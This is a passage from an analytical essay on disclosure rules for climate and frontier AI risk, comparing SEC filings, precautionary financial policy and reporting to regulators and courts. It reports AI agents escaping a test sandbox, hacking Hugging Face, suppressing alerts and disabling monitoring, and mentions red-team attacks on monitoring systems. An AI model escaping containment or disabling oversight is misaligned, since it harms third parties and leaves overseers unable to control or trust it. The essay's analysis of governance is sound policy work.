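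AI developers are harder to compare than cement makers, however. The cement makers faced the same tax, so investors could rank them without knowing how likely the tax was. Two AI developers may differ in their probability of causing a disaster, because one has a more capable model or weaker safeguards, and investors would then need to estimate each probability to rank them. Standard tests would help, but under SB 53 each developer chooses its own thresholds. A model that fails a test twice as often as another also isn't necessarily twice as likely to cause a catastrophe.

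The comparison does work for some risks that come from outside the company. For instance, a government might ban the largest models after an accident at one developer. Every other developer could report what such a ban would cost it, much as a cement maker can report what a carbon tax would cost it.

### Bringing AI into securities filings

Some supporters of AI disclosure prefer to start with ordinary business failures. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that companies report on AI in their existing SEC filings. They expect investors to reward good management of AI with a lower cost of capital and to punish poor management, the same mechanism Carney described.

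Strauss and colleagues take the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity as their model. Once a listed company decides that a cyber incident is material, it has four business days to report it on Form 8-K, the form for news that can't wait until the next regular report. It must also describe in its annual report how it manages cyber risk. Strauss and colleagues say that companies now disclose incidents faster and in a more comparable way, and seem to be putting more resources into cybersecurity. The group credits strong enforcement as well as the rule.

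They want the same two duties for AI. Form 8-K would get an item for AI incidents, which they define by the effect on the business. A company would have to report a change to a model only if the change meaningfully affected its operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. Their examples of incidents include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, and sudden loss of access to another company's model. The annual report would get a section on who oversees AI, how the company tests it, and which suppliers the company depends on. They counted 8-K filings and found that companies rarely used them to report AI risks.

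Strauss and colleagues also want the SEC to publish guidance on which AI matters are material, and to keep prosecuting companies that make false claims about AI. The guidance could list warning signs for companies to track, such as how often a model produces harmful output or users get around its safeguards. If one of these figures jumped, the company's lawyers would have to consider a filing, though the jump would not by itself trigger one.

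The last proposal from Strauss and colleagues concerns companies that avoid these duties by staying private. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when the proposal was written. Most companies once had to start reporting when they reached 500 shareholders. Congress raised that number to 2,000 in 2012, and a fund that pools money from many people can count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the fund's investors individually and cap how much a company can raise privately, perhaps at $1 billion over its lifetime. The proposal is less pressing for Anthropic now that it has decided to sell shares to the public.

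The analogy with cybersecurity is good for incidents such as AI outages and mispriced loans. Hackers attack companies constantly, so reports of the attacks build up a loss record, and reports of these other incidents would do the same. After some years, an analyst could calculate a pure premium from that record. An incident report is much less useful for pricing a catastrophe, because the loss has already happened by the time a company files it.

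In their opinion article *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) contrast two accounts of AI risk and say that only one belongs in corporate filings. That account treats AI as a commercial technology whose dangers come from companies competing for profit and market share. They leave out the other, in which a superintelligence escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. They build on the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the railways.

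The legal test that Strauss and colleagues rely on doesn't make this distinction. They cite *Basic v. Levinson*, which weighs probability against magnitude, and note that people who work on AI risk do the same. A small chance of ruin can pass that test, and Anthropic has since included existential risks in its own filing. The two stories also overlap more than Strauss and O'Reilly suggest. They complain that competition leads companies to deploy technology prematurely, and the same pressure could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Their claim that their approach rewards evidence over hype is stronger. Investors and courts can check whether an outage cost a company money, but they have little way to check a warning about superintelligence.

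The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee gave similar advice in December 2025, recommending that the agency issue guidance on what companies should disclose about the effects of AI. According to the D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025), the agency was unlikely to act on the recommendation.

Companies can disclose AI risks without waiting for the SEC. In July, the nonprofit Partnership on AI published a draft of its *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), which are voluntary and meant to help companies apply the reporting standards they already use, such as the IFRS ones, to AI, without creating a new standard. The draft uses much the same four headings as the TCFD and asks for material information about harm to other people as well as about the company's finances. Partnership on AI said in its launch post, *Investors Need Better Information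 About How Companies are Using AI*, that better disclosure would help investors "price in" risks that don't appear on a balance sheet.

The draft is more cautious about numbers than the post. It suggests that companies consider how likely their AI risks are, and pay special attention to unknown risks and risks they have incomplete information about. But it says that many AI risks are not suited to numeric measurement, and lets companies decide which figures would be useful. A company could follow all of this advice without giving investors any probabilities.

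Partnership on AI also rates incident reports and developers' documentation of a model's performance and limits as primary sources for insurers. It considers incident reports of limited use to investors. Strauss and colleagues' new 8-K item would at least put the incidents that matter financially into a filing that investors already read.

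## The case that radical uncertainty rules out efficient prices

Supporters of market pricing want companies to reveal how exposed they are and investors to judge the odds. Chenet and colleagues reply that nobody can judge the odds of most climate-related losses. Their argument has three steps:

1. To price a risk efficiently, investors need to know how likely the possible outcomes are.
2. For the financial effects of climate change, nobody can calculate this.
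3. So investors cannot price these effects efficiently, however much companies disclose.

### Why the probabilities are missing

Standard finance treats an asset's price as mainly a function of how likely its possible returns are, so pricing requires probabilities. The pure premium formula multiplies the frequency of a loss by its size, so it can't be used without a frequency. Chenet and colleagues quote the Nobel laureate Robert Lucas, who was sympathetic to markets, saying that economic reasoning "would be of no value" in cases of uncertainty.

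One obstacle to efficient prices is the number of possible futures. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, considered 411 paths that global emissions could take, of which 222 would meet a warming target of 1.5°C or 2°C and 189 lead to warmer worlds. Each path leaves open which countries and industries make the cuts. A ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whether it comes from Britain or Namibia, but which country taxes emissions matters greatly to shareholders in a British cement maker.

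Even if everyone knew the path, its effect on a particular company would be hard to work out. A carbon tax affects the company's suppliers and customers as well as its own costs, and a government that introduces a new tax has only a vague idea of what will happen. Investors then have to interpret the company's results, and banks have to decide whether to keep lending to it.

Those decisions change the size of the losses. If a new tax leads investors to sell shares in coal companies, funds that need cash may sell other shares too, which pushes down the prices of companies unrelated to coal. The losses depend on how many investors sell, so each investor has to guess what the others will do. Chenet and colleagues quote Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, who pointed out that Halley could rely on scientific laws to predict the return of his comet, while economic predictions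 depend on human behavior. Unlike Halley's forecast, an economic forecast can also change what it predicts.

Uncertainty grows the further ahead one looks. Chenet and colleagues note that it is easy to predict how many loaves the local bakery will sell tomorrow, but impossible to predict how many loaves Europeans will buy in January 2049.

They don't claim that all climate risk is like this. They treat much of the uncertainty in climate physics as error bars, and they think the climate of the next two or three decades is predictable enough, tipping points aside, for large-scale planning and financing of adaptation. Their argument mainly concerns near-term transition risk and long-term physical risk, so it does little to show that an insurer can't price next year's flood cover. Yet they drop this qualification when they sum up, writing that both physical and transition risks are subject to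 radical uncertainty.

### Scenarios and stress tests

Regulators largely accept that they can't forecast climate losses, so many prefer scenarios. In a stress test, a regulator describes a bad scenario and asks how much each bank would lose in it. The usual test compares one bad scenario with business as usual over one to three years, and assumes that people will react as they did in the past. Chenet and colleagues doubt that past behavior helps much in predicting how people will react to an unprecedented event.

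Their main example is a climate stress test that the Bank of England proposed in *The 2021 biennial exploratory scenario on the financial risks from climate change* (2019). As they describe it, the Bank planned to test the assets that banks held in 2020 against scenarios running as far as 2050, and against the physical damage expected by 2080. But even a 30-year mortgage granted in 2020 ends in 2050. Banks in rich economies have doubled in size relative to GDP since 1980, and most of their lending now goes to households instead of firms, so a bank in 2080 may look nothing like one in 2020.

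Assuming a fixed balance sheet is easier to defend given the Bank of England's stated aim, which was to test "current business models" and see how much they would need to adjust. For that, it makes sense to ask what would happen to a bank that carried on as it was. *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) describes the scenarios as illustrations, "not forecasts". The Bank found that banks and insurers could probably absorb the costs without material risks to their solvency. This finding is reassuring about the scenarios the Bank chose, but an investor can't learn from it how likely a worse one is.

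Chenet and colleagues say that scenarios could be a sound guide if there were enough of them to represent the plausible futures, or if everyone agreed that a few of them marked the extremes. Nobody has settled how many would be enough or what counts as extreme. Even with a perfect set, it would still be hard to work out how each scenario would affect company profits and bank losses. Economists working on a French stress test conceded that scenarios must include numbers to be useful to banks, and that these numbers often come from the models that scenarios were supposed to replace.

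*Developing a precautionary approach to financial policy* (Chenet, Kedward and colleagues, 2022) adds that regulators combine these models by feeding the output of a climate model into an economic model, and that model's output into a model of company finances. Nobody designed the models to work together, so they may rest on conflicting assumptions, and an error in one carries into the next.

They still see uses for modeling, such as comparing the effects of different policies or studying one industry in one region over a few years. The cement maker's $100 carbon tax scenario is similarly limited. It is a reasonably good way to answer a narrow question, as long as nobody mistakes the answer for a forecast.

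### Allied critics

In *Climate Change and Financial Instability*, Christophers (2017) argues against disclosure on the grounds that regulators are trusting investors to discipline companies in ways that the financial crisis of 2007–2009 gave regulators good reason to doubt. His argument doesn't depend on missing probabilities, because investors could have excellent estimates and still fail to act on them. He warns that the policy could produce the "climate Minsky moment" that regulators want to avoid. The Financial Stability Board's *Resolving the climate paradox* uses this term for the sudden markdown of assets that Carney had warned about.

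Financial Regulation International's *Financial instability in the Anthropocene* says that mandatory disclosure does not account for radical uncertainty or for moral hazard, which is the tendency to take bigger risks when somebody else will bear the losses. A bank that expects a government rescue has less reason to read a climate report carefully, however good the report is.

The "green swan" report (2020), by Bolton and colleagues for the Banque de France and the Bank for International Settlements, is closer to the position of Chenet and colleagues, who cite it as identifying the same problem of radical uncertainty. They also draw on it when they call for governments to do more and for countries to coordinate. The report matters partly because its publishers are a central bank and an institution that serves central banks, and central banks are among the institutions that Chenet and colleagues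 criticize. Luiz Pereira da Silva, a co-author, said later in 2020 that green swans require immediate action and coordination more than better risk models.

In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), Mervyn King and the economist John Kay make the much broader claim that most critical decisions allow no forecast or probability distribution on which anyone could sensibly rely. They replace Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty with one between resolvable uncertainty, which probability theory can handle, and radical uncertainty. According to Law & Liberty's *Risk, Uncertainty, and the Lies We Tell Ourselves about the Difference*, they blame the 2007–2008 crisis on people who mistook radical uncertainty for manageable risk.

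Kay and King are less gloomy about uncertainty than the climate critics, and see it as a source of creativity and profit. They advise choosing strategies that would work in many possible futures instead of inventing numbers. A company or an investor can do this without new regulation. But if Kay and King are right that radical uncertainty affects most important decisions, climate change is not such a special case, which is a problem for Chenet and colleagues.

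### What follows for prices

Chenet and colleagues make several claims about prices, including that a risk without a calculable probability "cannot be priced". This can be true of an insurance policy, but not of shares in oil companies, which trade every day whether or not anyone can calculate the probability of the risk.

The claim that market prices are "always incorrect" for assets with a lot of radical uncertainty is also too strong. Somebody would need a better estimate of an asset's value to know that its price is incorrect, and the argument's premise is that nobody can calculate one. The premise does imply that nobody can show the price to be right. An investor who thinks it is wrong has no loss record with which to persuade the others, so there is little to correct the price if they get carried away.

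In the earlier example of a share that pays $10 a year, suppose investors know only that the yearly chance of ruin is somewhere between 0.5% and 2%. At a 5% return, the share is worth about $181 if the chance is 0.5% and $140 if it is 2%. Any price in that range is consistent with what investors know. Even if the company disclosed everything, the share could lose more than a fifth of its value just because investors became more pessimistic.

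Investors can still use information to rule out some prices as too high, even when they can't identify the correct one. Nobody who wants a 5% return should pay $220 for the share, since it would be worth only $200 even if ruin were impossible.

The bread example illustrates the difficulty that Kay and King raise. At a 5% return, about a third of that $200 comes from payments more than 22 years away. If nobody can predict European bread sales in January 2049, nobody can reliably value a big bakery company today. Radical uncertainty would then rule out efficient prices for most long-lived companies, including those with little exposure to climate change. Chenet and colleagues might accept this, but few people conclude that bakeries should stop publishing accounts. To single out climate risk, critics have to show that its uncertainty is larger or that mistakes about it do more harm. Irreversible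 damage and the danger of many assets losing value at once are better reasons for special treatment than the lack of a probability.

The premises offer the least support for the claim that disclosure won't improve prices. The earlier comparison of two cement makers depended only on how much each would lose if the tax were imposed. A disclosure that corrects a mistake about the size of that loss therefore helps the price reflect better information, however likely the tax is.

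Complex mechanisms weaken this defense. The cement maker that would pay only $10 million in carbon tax might depend on a customer that the tax would put out of business, and so lose more than the one that would pay $50 million. Disclosure can also do harm if it prompts everyone to sell at once. The comparison between companies is more reliable when the loss comes directly from a shock that both of them face than when it depends on how other companies and investors respond.

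Chenet and colleagues, though known as critics of disclosure, want the rules to be compulsory and standardized. They expect the current approach to have limited impact, and point to signs that money has kept flowing to fossil fuels since it began. Armour and colleagues also want compulsory disclosure, but the two groups disagree, mainly about how much it can accomplish and whether financial regulators should wait to see its effects before doing anything else.

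*Troubled ontologies* (Taeger and Beunza, 2026) objects that critics such as Chenet and colleagues and Christophers treat markets as fixed, when new rules and tools can change how markets work. Its best example is the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors that has grown from eight members to more than 120. The network publishes climate scenarios that dozens of its members have used. Taeger and Beunza say that some central bankers joined as sceptics and came to support actively steering money toward the transition.

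This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks investors and regulators can never learn, but a weaker reply to the argument about probabilities, because a new tool can become standard without being accurate. Taeger and Beunza acknowledge that such tools can go wrong. For example, none of the network's current sets of scenarios fully models sea-level rise, which threatens the existence of some small island states. If investors all adopted those scenarios, their prices would be consistent but could still leave out one of the largest physical risks.

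### Precautionary financial policy

Chenet and colleagues want central banks and financial supervisors to act before anyone can measure the risk. They call this precautionary financial policy. It borrows from the precautionary principle, which has its roots in the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*. The German principle separates activities that could end in catastrophe, which governments should prevent at all costs, from merely harmful ones, where they can weigh costs and benefits. Similarly, under the UN climate convention of 1992, countries should not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage.

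The policy also builds on macroprudential regulation, which aims to protect the financial system as a whole. Before 2008, regulators mostly checked that each bank was sound. A mortgage could look safe to the bank that made it because house prices were rising, but prices were rising partly because so many banks were making mortgages. After the crisis, regulators gained powers to limit the size of mortgages relative to borrowers' incomes or the value of their homes. They watched a few indicators, such as mortgage lending relative to GDP, and used their judgment without first calculating the ideal amount of mortgage debt.

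Someone can support system-wide rules without accepting the whole argument about radical uncertainty. Steele (2020) argues for them in *Avoiding the ‘Climate Lehman Moment’* while treating climate change as a possible shock from outside the financial system. Chenet and colleagues think banks and investors help create the shock, which gives regulators a reason to change what banks finance as well as to prepare them for losses.

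They suggest several instruments:

- **Higher capital requirements for "dirty" loans.** Banks, like insurers, hold capital to absorb losses. If a bank must hold capital worth 8% of a loan, it needs $8 million for a $100 million loan to an oil company. Raising the loan's risk weight from 100% to 150% would make that $12 million. One proposal for new fossil fuel lending would require the full $100 million.
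- **Limits on lending.** A regulator could cap the share of a bank's loans that goes to fossil fuels, and ban loans for the dirtiest uses, such as thermal coal, within a year or two.
- **Changes to what central banks buy.** One study found that 63% of the assets in a European Central Bank program to buy corporate debt came from businesses in the highest-emitting sectors. The Bank of England has since excluded activities related to thermal coal from its own program.
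- **A reversed burden of proof.** A regulator would publish a list of undesirable activities. Banks would have to stop financing them or show that a particular loan did not make net-zero emissions harder to reach.

A regulator can use any of these without estimating the chance of a loss, but it must know which activities to discourage. Chenet and colleagues think climate science is clear enough to single out fossil fuels, and coal in particular, while people still argue about what counts as green. They reject lower capital requirements for green loans partly for this reason and partly because they think banks already have too little capital. A precautionary policy for frontier AI would be harder to write, because people agree much less on which activities to discourage.

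The 2022 paper extends the policy to biodiversity. Chenet and colleagues argue that losses from the decline of nature are even harder to calculate than losses from climate change, because the damage is more local and scientists know less about it. The damage can also happen more abruptly. They suggest banning finance for the clearance of old-growth forests, which nobody can replace in a reasonable time. There is some evidence that such rules work. Brazil's central bank restricted loans to borrowers who broke environmental rules, which didn't require it to price the risk of losing a forest. A study of 2003–2011 found that restrictions of this kind led to a material fall in deforestation.

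The case for higher capital requirements is less straightforward. In their original paper, Chenet and colleagues concede that there is no strong evidence that loans to high-emitting companies are currently riskier. A young solar company may be more likely to default than an established oil company. The oil loan becomes riskier only once a transition is under way, and Chenet and colleagues want regulators to help bring about an orderly transition. This goes further than protecting banks, and it means accepting some extra transition risk now to reduce physical risk later.

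The Bank of England and the European Central Bank have been reluctant to go this far. When they launched their climate stress tests, they said they would not use the results directly to set capital requirements, and that they needed more evidence that green and dirty activities differ in risk. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements wrote in 2022 that there was "no clear case" for system-wide capital rules on climate. If the difference in risk appears only after the transition begins, a regulator who waits for evidence of it will act too late to help start the transition.

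### Who judges the danger

Regulators who take a precautionary approach still have to judge how likely things are. Chenet and colleagues want regulators to avoid large losses in every scenario, regardless of its probability, and to plan around the worst plausible one, such as 6°C of warming. But somebody has to decide which scenarios are plausible. A sudden stop in lending to fossil fuel companies could also conceivably cause a banking crisis. A regulator who accepts some danger of a banking crisis to reduce the danger of extreme warming has judged likelihoods, even without putting numbers on them.

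Some critics doubt that climate change threatens the financial system at all. Wilkinson (2020), in *Is climate change a key risk to global financial stability?*, complained that the governor of New Zealand's central bank had called climate change a key risk in a speech, but that neither the speech nor the material he cited established this. Supporters of precaution can't answer with the probability of a climate-driven financial crisis, because they say nobody can calculate it. They can only describe how a crisis might happen and argue that the scenario is plausible enough to justify the cost of prevention.

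Chenet and colleagues reply that waiting is also risky. Regulators who ask for more research have not said how much knowledge would be enough, so they could go on asking until it was too late. According to the IPCC, each year's delay in starting to cut emissions takes about two years off the time left to reach zero on a path that keeps warming below 1.5°C. Acting early also lets regulators see how banks respond and adjust the rules. This is a strong argument for modest measures that a regulator can reverse, but a weaker one for bans that would close an industry.

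If regulators must rely on judgment, it matters who they are and who gave them the job. Critics usually object that unelected central bankers should not decide which industries get credit. Chenet and colleagues reply that since 2008 most central banks in rich countries have had a clear duty to keep the financial system stable, and that this duty covers threats from any part of the economy. They put its horizon at roughly 10 to 16 years, a little longer than Carney did, but that is still short for physical risks that peak late in the century.

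They also argue that central banks are better suited to the task because their independence lets them take unpopular decisions. Governments made central banks independent so that politicians couldn't push for cheap credit before an election, and later gave many of them powers over mortgages because voters dislike limits on borrowing. Politicians face similar pressure from energy companies, and from households that don't want higher bills.

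The 2022 paper puts more weight on democratic consent. Chenet and colleagues cite a survey of 135 central banks in which only 12% had an explicit sustainability mandate, while another 40% had a duty to support government policy, which could include sustainability. They say central banks will probably need to work more closely with governments to exclude whole activities from finance. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier case for independence, since a central bank that takes its list of banned activities from ministers is exposed to the same pressure from lobbyists and voters as they are. The Bank of England's exclusion of thermal coal is easier to defend than a ban that a central bank devised alone, because the government had first added its climate goals to the Bank's mandate.

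## The case for disclosure to governments, courts and the public

To take precautions, regulators need to know what companies are doing, but they don't need investors to price the danger. Some supporters of disclosure therefore care little about whether investors can do so. They would consider a disclosure law successful if it led a government to warn people in time or helped a court make a careless company pay, even if share prices didn't change.

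In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### Telling the people who can act

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give three goals for reporting: to make people aware of new dangers, to push developers to take more care, and to give governments enough information to regulate well. Markets can do little to achieve the third. If a developer finds that an unreleased model can break into power grids, an investor who learns of it can sell shares, but a government can warn the grid operators and have its own security experts test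 the model.

Kolt and colleagues would send different information to different people. For cybersecurity, their scheme looks roughly like this:

| Information | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training data and hardware; known flaws in the software used for training | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests; break-ins by a model; near misses | Government, other developers, independent experts |
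| Safeguards | Encryption; limits on who can use the model and how | Government, other developers, independent experts |

Other developers receive reports only if they contribute their own. An incident report would describe what the model did but not how the company built it, and copies for other developers and outside experts could leave out the company's name. A government could restrict a report on biological weapons to the agency that deals with them. Kolt and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. For instance, a new way of making models follow instructions is both a safeguard and a trade secret.

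*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need to hear about dangerous capabilities before release, because otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the models that developers use for their own research. It recommends that developers disclose how long these models work without human direction, and what share of their changes to the training of new models a human expert reviews. California's SB 53 already requires summaries of the risks from internal use, but it doesn't explicitly require them to include such facts.

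SB 53 also did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for a reportable incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The public learned of it because the two companies chose to disclose it. This is a serious failure for a law meant to give the government early warning, though legislators could fix it by lowering the threshold.

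### Making companies look

A company has to assess a risk before it can report its assessment, so a reporting duty can change what managers know even if few people outside the company read the report.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes what a thorough assessment would involve. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, such as a 10% yearly chance that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then breaks the possible attack into steps, and experts estimate how much a model with a given score on hacking tests would improve an attacker's odds at each step. The developer uses these estimates to derive pairs of thresholds. If the model's test score exceeds the first threshold in a pair, the safeguards must stop at least the share of misuse attempts set by the second.

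US aviation rules set an explicit risk tolerance of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues found that no AI developer had set an explicit risk tolerance. They would prefer regulators to set it, as aviation regulators do.

Without a loss record, the experts' estimates are opinions, much like an investor's. Unlike an investor's estimate, though, theirs can be useful even if the 10% is badly wrong, because the developer has to test its safeguards and may discover that they fail half the time.

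The assessment needs to contain the scenarios, the test results and the reasons for accepting whatever risk remains. It doesn't have to be public, but somebody outside the company should be able to demand and check it. Charnock and colleagues report that an employee of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities, even though Anthropic's own staff presumably had good reason to look for them.

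Without that kind of scrutiny, the duty can produce little more than paperwork. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Companies complied with the formal procedures while serious safety problems persisted.

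### A standard for courts

Kierans and colleagues focus mainly on how courts could use such documents. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. It often starts with what others in the industry do, but it can look beyond that. In 1932, a US court held a tugboat owner responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boat had no working radio to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried a radio at the time, but one was cheap compared with the cargo.

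The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later turned this comparison into a formula. A defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. That product is also the insurer's pure premium. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would prevent a $10 billion disaster. By Hand's formula, a company that skips it is negligent if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 1 in 10,000. Without a loss record, neither a court nor an insurer can tell whether the chance is above that threshold.

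A written standard makes the court's task easier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary guide to managing AI risk. The guide's section on generative AI suggests that developers have a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. A court can find out whether a company had such a plan without estimating any probability. Kierans and colleagues argue that courts may treat the guide as evidence of reasonable care, particularly against a company that has warned of catastrophe and promised to follow such standards.

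Kierans and colleagues overstate developers' liability when they say that a company without a plan would be liable for any resulting damage and that many developers already seem to be in breach of their duty. A court can consider a voluntary guide but doesn't have to follow it. The victim must also show that the missing plan caused the harm. Kierans and colleagues themselves point out that courts struggle to separate a doctor's mistake from a fault in an AI system, even in hospitals, where doctors supervise the software.

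To be useful in court, the record should cover the capabilities the developer discovered during training, the safeguards it chose, and why it decided to continue. The record can stay confidential until a lawsuit, when a judge can order the developer to hand it over. But people who have been harmed may not know enough to sue. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have helped them get records about high-risk AI systems, then abandoned it in 2025. The EU AI Act gives the AI Office access to developers' documentation on the most capable models, but doesn't give victims the same access.

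### Holding companies to their word

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices.

Part of the case compares OpenAI's statements with its conduct. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint also says OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked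 Hugging Face*. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has been open about its efforts to fix the problem.

Negligence suits usually come after the harm, which is too late for a catastrophe. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices now, so this kind of case could help prevent a disaster as well as punish those who cause one, but it depends on a smaller incident happening first.

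Private citizens can cite a company's promises too. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii asks for a pause on OpenAI's products there until the company carries out safety measures it has itself called for, such as its earlier commitment to devote 20% of its resources to safety research. Private citizens can't bring such a suit under SB 53, which leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

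Employees are best placed to notice when a company breaks its word. SB 53 lets some of them sue an employer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). But Luskin objects in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that the law leaves out contractors, outside auditors and most of the engineers who might see something go wrong.

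A company's safety promises must be public and specific if others are to hold it to them. Nobody can show that a company failed to "take safety seriously", but if it says that a human expert reviews every change to the training code, one employee with a counterexample can prove it wrong. This gives companies a reason to promise as little as the law allows.

### Secrecy and prices

Unlike investors, governments and courts can use confidential documents. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its unreleased model can help design a dangerous virus. The regulator may persuade the company to delay the release, which could be the best possible outcome for the public. But anyone who buys the company's shares before the delay becomes public still pays the old price, which is too high.

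Confidential reporting also weakens the argument that a company's silence shows it has something to hide. If every developer has a respectable reason to withhold the details of its safety tests, investors can't infer much when one of them does.

The reasons for secrecy are often good. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of a developer's safeguards could help attackers get around them, and could even help a model trying to evade control. News that a company had moved much of its computing power into automated research might also make competitors rush to do the same. The researchers suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outsiders. Some facts, such as how an internal model relates to those on sale, could become public after a short delay.

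Delaying publication works well for ordinary software flaws, because the company can fix the flaw first. Kierans and colleagues point out that a developer can't simply patch a model that has learned to help with weapons, and may have to retrain it fully. The details might then have to stay secret for as long as anyone uses the model.

A company can often tell investors that a model has crossed a danger threshold, and what a delay would cost, without revealing what an attacker wants to know, which is how to use the capability. Thieves would learn from even a bare announcement which model is worth stealing, but investors would be much better informed than if only a regulator saw the report.

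### Reports that nobody can use

A government gains little from reports it can't understand or act on. Kolt and colleagues say recipients need technical skill, good security, legal authority and independence, and they expect governments to take a long time to acquire them. Their proposal depends more on recipients having these qualities than on who receives which document.

SB 53 gives California information but little power over a model's release. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for relying on disclosure instead of requiring approval before sale. Even getting information can be difficult. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted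 messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

One argument for disclosure is that governments need information to decide which powers to take. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that a government that acts too early may entrench bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and agree that the state must strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

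California has begun to go further. In September 2026 the governor signed two laws that set up a framework for independent AI audits and a register of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). On November 18 the state proposed safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). SB 53's incident reports probably deserve little credit for this, since the year's best-known incident fell outside them. The whole approach also assumes there will be enough time to pass another law between the first clear warnings and the first disaster.

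### Candor as evidence

Companies also have reason to fear that honest reports will be used against them in court. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, Florida's suit says the company's safety team later admitted that the testing process for its GPT-4o model was "squeezed". A lawyer who read these complaints might well advise other developers to write less down. Kolt and colleagues worry that a duty to disclose test results could deter some companies from testing rigorously.

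But ignorance isn't a complete defense. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts have used manufacturers' internal risk assessments as evidence of which hazards were "known or knowable". A developer that avoids an obvious test may still have to explain why it didn't know the result, and a law can also require the test.

Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbor that would protect companies from liability arising from their reports. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would go further by protecting developers from lawsuits over harm caused by users who misuse their models, provided the developers accept private oversight. As a milder alternative, it suggests that courts presume these developers took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. Kierans and colleagues prefer a cap on liability for developers who obtain a safety certificate,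 modeled on the US liability cap for nuclear accidents.

A full shield would defeat much of the purpose of giving courts a written standard, because a company could ignore its own procedures without being held liable. A presumption of reasonable care is better in this respect, since a victim could overcome it by showing that the company hadn't followed its procedures. Legislators could also protect the report without protecting the conduct it describes. If a developer promptly told the government that its agents had escaped, nobody could use that report against it in court, but a victim could still sue over the escape with other evidence. This would suit confidential reports to a regulator but not promises to the public, which are of little use unless people can use them against the company.

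## The case against special disclosure mandates

The climate and AI rules each single out one kind of risk and specify what companies must report about it. Opponents of these mandates would rely instead on the general duty to disclose material information.

### One duty for every danger

For risks with no loss record, the general duty has the advantage that legislators don't have to foresee the danger when they write the law. They usually pass a special mandate after people have started to worry about a risk. Under Item 105, a company has to report a material danger that no legislator has heard of if its own managers know about it. Anthropic warned investors of existential risks even though the SEC has no rule on AI catastrophe.

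The general duty also lets each company decide which risks deserve the most space. A cement maker can write mainly about carbon taxes and a software company mainly about hackers. A climate mandate makes both consider the same long list of climate questions.

However, the general duty covers only risks to the investment, and it doesn't make managers investigate a danger they would rather not measure. It also didn't make Anthropic file any risk factors until the company wanted to sell shares to the public. Opponents can accept these limits and argue that securities law exists for investors, and that other laws should protect everyone else. That division is coherent, but it means the general duty can't replace a law like SB 53, which is meant to protect the public.

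### Why the SEC wants to rescind its climate rule

The SEC adopted its climate rule in 2024 by a 3–2 vote. Two years later, under new leadership, it argued against the rule in a proposal to rescind it.

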